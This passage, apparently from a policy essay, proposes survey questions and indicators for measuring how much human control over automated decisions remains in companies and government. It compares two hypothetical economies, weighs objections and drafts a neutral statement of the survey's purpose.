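| AI in government | Narrowing | Number of registered systems that help to decide on permits and benefits | A cheap source of data | Policy making, security, and the number of people affected |
| AI in government | Separating | Number of such decisions by software alone, by officials with software and by officials alone, with the share later changed | How control varies between services | Policy making and most security work |

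The spending indicator shows why separate figures are often more useful than a single headline figure. For example, a wholesaler's software might spend $2 million a year reordering stock. No employee approves the individual orders, but a manager set a limit of $5,000 per order and checks the accounts every month. The narrowed indicator would count the whole $2 million. Some readers would call that spending unsupervised, while others would say the manager supervises it sensibly. A table that reported the limit and the monthly check would let both groups use the same figures.

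### Questions for a company

The separated version of the first indicator needs a short questionnaire to trace a particular kind of decision from the software to the person who can change it. Existing surveys instead cover whether companies use AI or whether workers can contest an automated decision. An agency would choose two or three areas for each company, such as hiring, prices or customer refunds, and send the questions to whoever manages each area.

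1. **In the last three months, what did software do in this area?** It made decisions; it recommended decisions or ranked the options; it did neither; don't know.
2. **Did an employee approve each result before it took effect?** Yes, every result; some results; no results; don't know.
3. **Who could change a result?** The employee handling the case; a manager; another team; the software supplier; nobody; don't know. (Choose all that apply.)
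4. **Out of every 100 results, about how many did someone change?** Enter a number, and state whether it comes from records or is an estimate; don't know.

A company whose software did neither of the things listed in the first question would skip the last three. None of the questions implies that software should have more or less control, so a company that is proud of its automation can answer them as easily as one that avoids it.

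Companies would need instructions on what counts as a result. In the earlier hiring example, the company would give a misleading answer to the fourth question if it counted only the one person it hired. It should count all 200 scores, including those of the 180 people whose applications the manager never saw. Cognitive interviews would show whether respondents do this without help.

Such a questionnaire cannot easily establish whether a company meets all three of California's conditions for human involvement. A company can report that a reviewer has the authority to change a decision. Its answer about whether the reviewer understands the software is less reliable, since few managers would tell a government survey that their staff do not understand it.

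### Two economies

Two hypothetical economies have 100 firms each. Every firm makes 1,000 decisions a year about its staff and customers, and a firm that uses an automated decision system uses it for all 1,000.

In Economy A, 60 firms use automated decision systems. Their employees write the rules the software follows, approve every result and change 15 percent of them. In Economy B, only 30 firms use such systems, but the results take effect immediately and nobody can change them.

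| Measure | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using automated decision systems | 60% | 30% |
| Decisions that software made or recommended | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Results that an employee approved | 60,000 | 0 |
| Results that someone could change | 60,000 | 0 |
| Results that someone did change | 9,000 | 0 |
| Share of all decisions that nobody could change | 0% | 30% |

The usage rate is twice as high in Economy A, so treating it as a measure of lost influence would suggest that people there had lost more. The approval and override questions reverse the ranking. The legal definitions can also produce opposite rankings. If both economies applied Canada's wording to private firms, 60 percent of A's decisions and 30 percent of B's would count as automated. Under California's privacy definition, the shares would be zero and 30 percent if A's reviewers met its three conditions.

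The figure for Economy A is less precise if some employees may be approving results without reading them. If 10 of its firms report no changed results, a statistician who cannot tell whether employees there read the results could publish a range of zero to 10 percent for the share of Economy A's decisions that had no effective human control. Economy B's figure would still be higher, and the ranking would become uncertain only if at least 30 of A's 60 firms reported no changes.

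The share of changed results is therefore a useful check but a poor target. If better software reduced A's share from 15 to 3 percent, A's employees would still have the same power to intervene.

The four questions also do not record one difference between the economies, which is that A's employees wrote the rules. If a foreign supplier had written them, and the staff could change only individual results, the answers would be the same. A fifth question on who sets the software's rules or goals would fix this with little extra work. Weighting also matters, because real firms differ in size and a few very large ones could make most of a country's decisions.

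### Objections to the rewritten measure

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that using AI can also empower people, which is an objection to any measure of adoption. The post argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many would be pleased with how much work it did. Kulveit and colleagues would probably accept this, since they list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement among the open research questions.

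This is a decisive objection to using the adoption rate alone. It has less force against the full questionnaire, which separates software that staff control from software that they do not. Even so, control is different from benefit. A nurse might have full authority over a scheduling program and hate correcting it, while a colleague might happily leave the rota to the software. The forum post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also suggests that people are less empowered when they cannot predict what a system will do. For example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who can only choose among the images a program offers. Interviewers could ask about predictability without assuming that it is always desirable.

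Approval without serious review is a harder problem. An employee who approves 400 results in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. Commenters in California wanted the privacy rule to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. The agency replied that its requirement to analyse the output already included the necessary time. A survey could record how many cases each reviewer handles per day, a factual figure that would let readers judge whether the review could have been serious.

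A stronger test is to send reviewers cases they ought to reject and count how many they let through. If a company planted 50 wrong refund decisions among 5,000, staff who caught 45 were clearly checking the decisions, while staff who caught only three probably were not. A statistical agency could hardly plant errors in a company's daily work, but it could ask whether the company runs such tests and what it finds. A reply to the forum post warns that planted cases mostly reveal the failures the tester expects. They may miss an employee who notices a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of legal liability, or a company that takes months to correct a mistake.

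Companies may also exaggerate their human oversight. A California employer that relies solely on software to dismiss people would now be admitting to breaking the law if it reported this. Statistical agencies reduce the problem by promising not to pass individual answers to regulators, but some employers will not believe them.

The questionnaire is narrower than the concern that prompted it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about companies, culture and the state, but legal definitions of automated decisions tend to leave out the last two. Colorado's law excludes advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation, so it doesn't cover the software that chooses which songs or news people are shown. Canada's directive excludes systems that support policy decisions, so a tax office could report every automated penalty while its ministry let AI write the tax policy without reporting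 it. Questions for government departments and surveys of audiences could cover part of the gap, but nobody should present figures from companies as a measure of human influence over society.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it needed to, which approval questions don't cover. The organisation would need people who still have the expertise. An agency could treat this as a matter of business continuity and ask, "If this software were unavailable for a week, could your staff make these decisions?" The question would interest an insurer as much as a researcher who fears a permanent loss of control. The Canadian directive already requires plans for when some systems become unavailable.

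### Disclosing where the idea came from

A neutral label can damage trust if it hides why a survey was proposed. For example, a group worried about gradual disempowerment might propose a survey of automated decision systems and say only that it wants better business statistics. If a journalist later found the group's internal memo, companies would feel deceived and the agency would look either naive or complicit. If the group had openly proposed an index of disempowerment, companies would at least have known what its supporters believed.

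The proposers can avoid this by stating the purpose openly. A statistic can be impartial even if the people who request it care about the result. Trade unions ask for figures on workplace injuries because they want fewer injuries, and an agency that chooses its own definitions can still count the injuries fairly. For a survey of automated decisions, the agency should also test the questions with people who disagree about AI. The proposers could strengthen their case by naming in advance a result that would reduce their concern, such as wider use of software with no fall in the share of decisions that staff can change.

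Disclosure could influence the answers. A company that read on the questionnaire that the survey was about the loss of human control might report more careful approvals than it carried out. The agency can limit this by describing the survey on the form, accurately, as one about how organisations make decisions, and publishing the full history of the proposal elsewhere, where any respondent can read it. It should not deny that history if someone asks.

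A statement of user need that met these conditions might read as follows:

> *Proposed survey topic: how organisations use software to make decisions*
>
> Companies and public bodies use software to make or recommend decisions about staff, customers and suppliers. Official surveys show how many companies use AI, but not which decisions software makes, whether an employee approves each case, who can change the result or how often that happens. Employers' associations want to know how many businesses a new rule would affect and what it would cost them. Trade unions want to know where workers have someone to appeal to. Software companies want to know which forms of human control their customers use, and regulators want to know whether legally required human review takes place. Insurers want to estimate the risk of errors that nobody checks. Economists want to compare the productivity of firms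 that approve each result with that of firms that do not. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment want to know whether people are losing influence over organisations' decisions. These researchers proposed the topic and expect human influence to decline, while other users expect automation to give people more control, or have no view. The statistical agency should consult all of these groups before deciding on the definitions and questions, and the survey should be equally able to show a loss of human control, a gain or no change.
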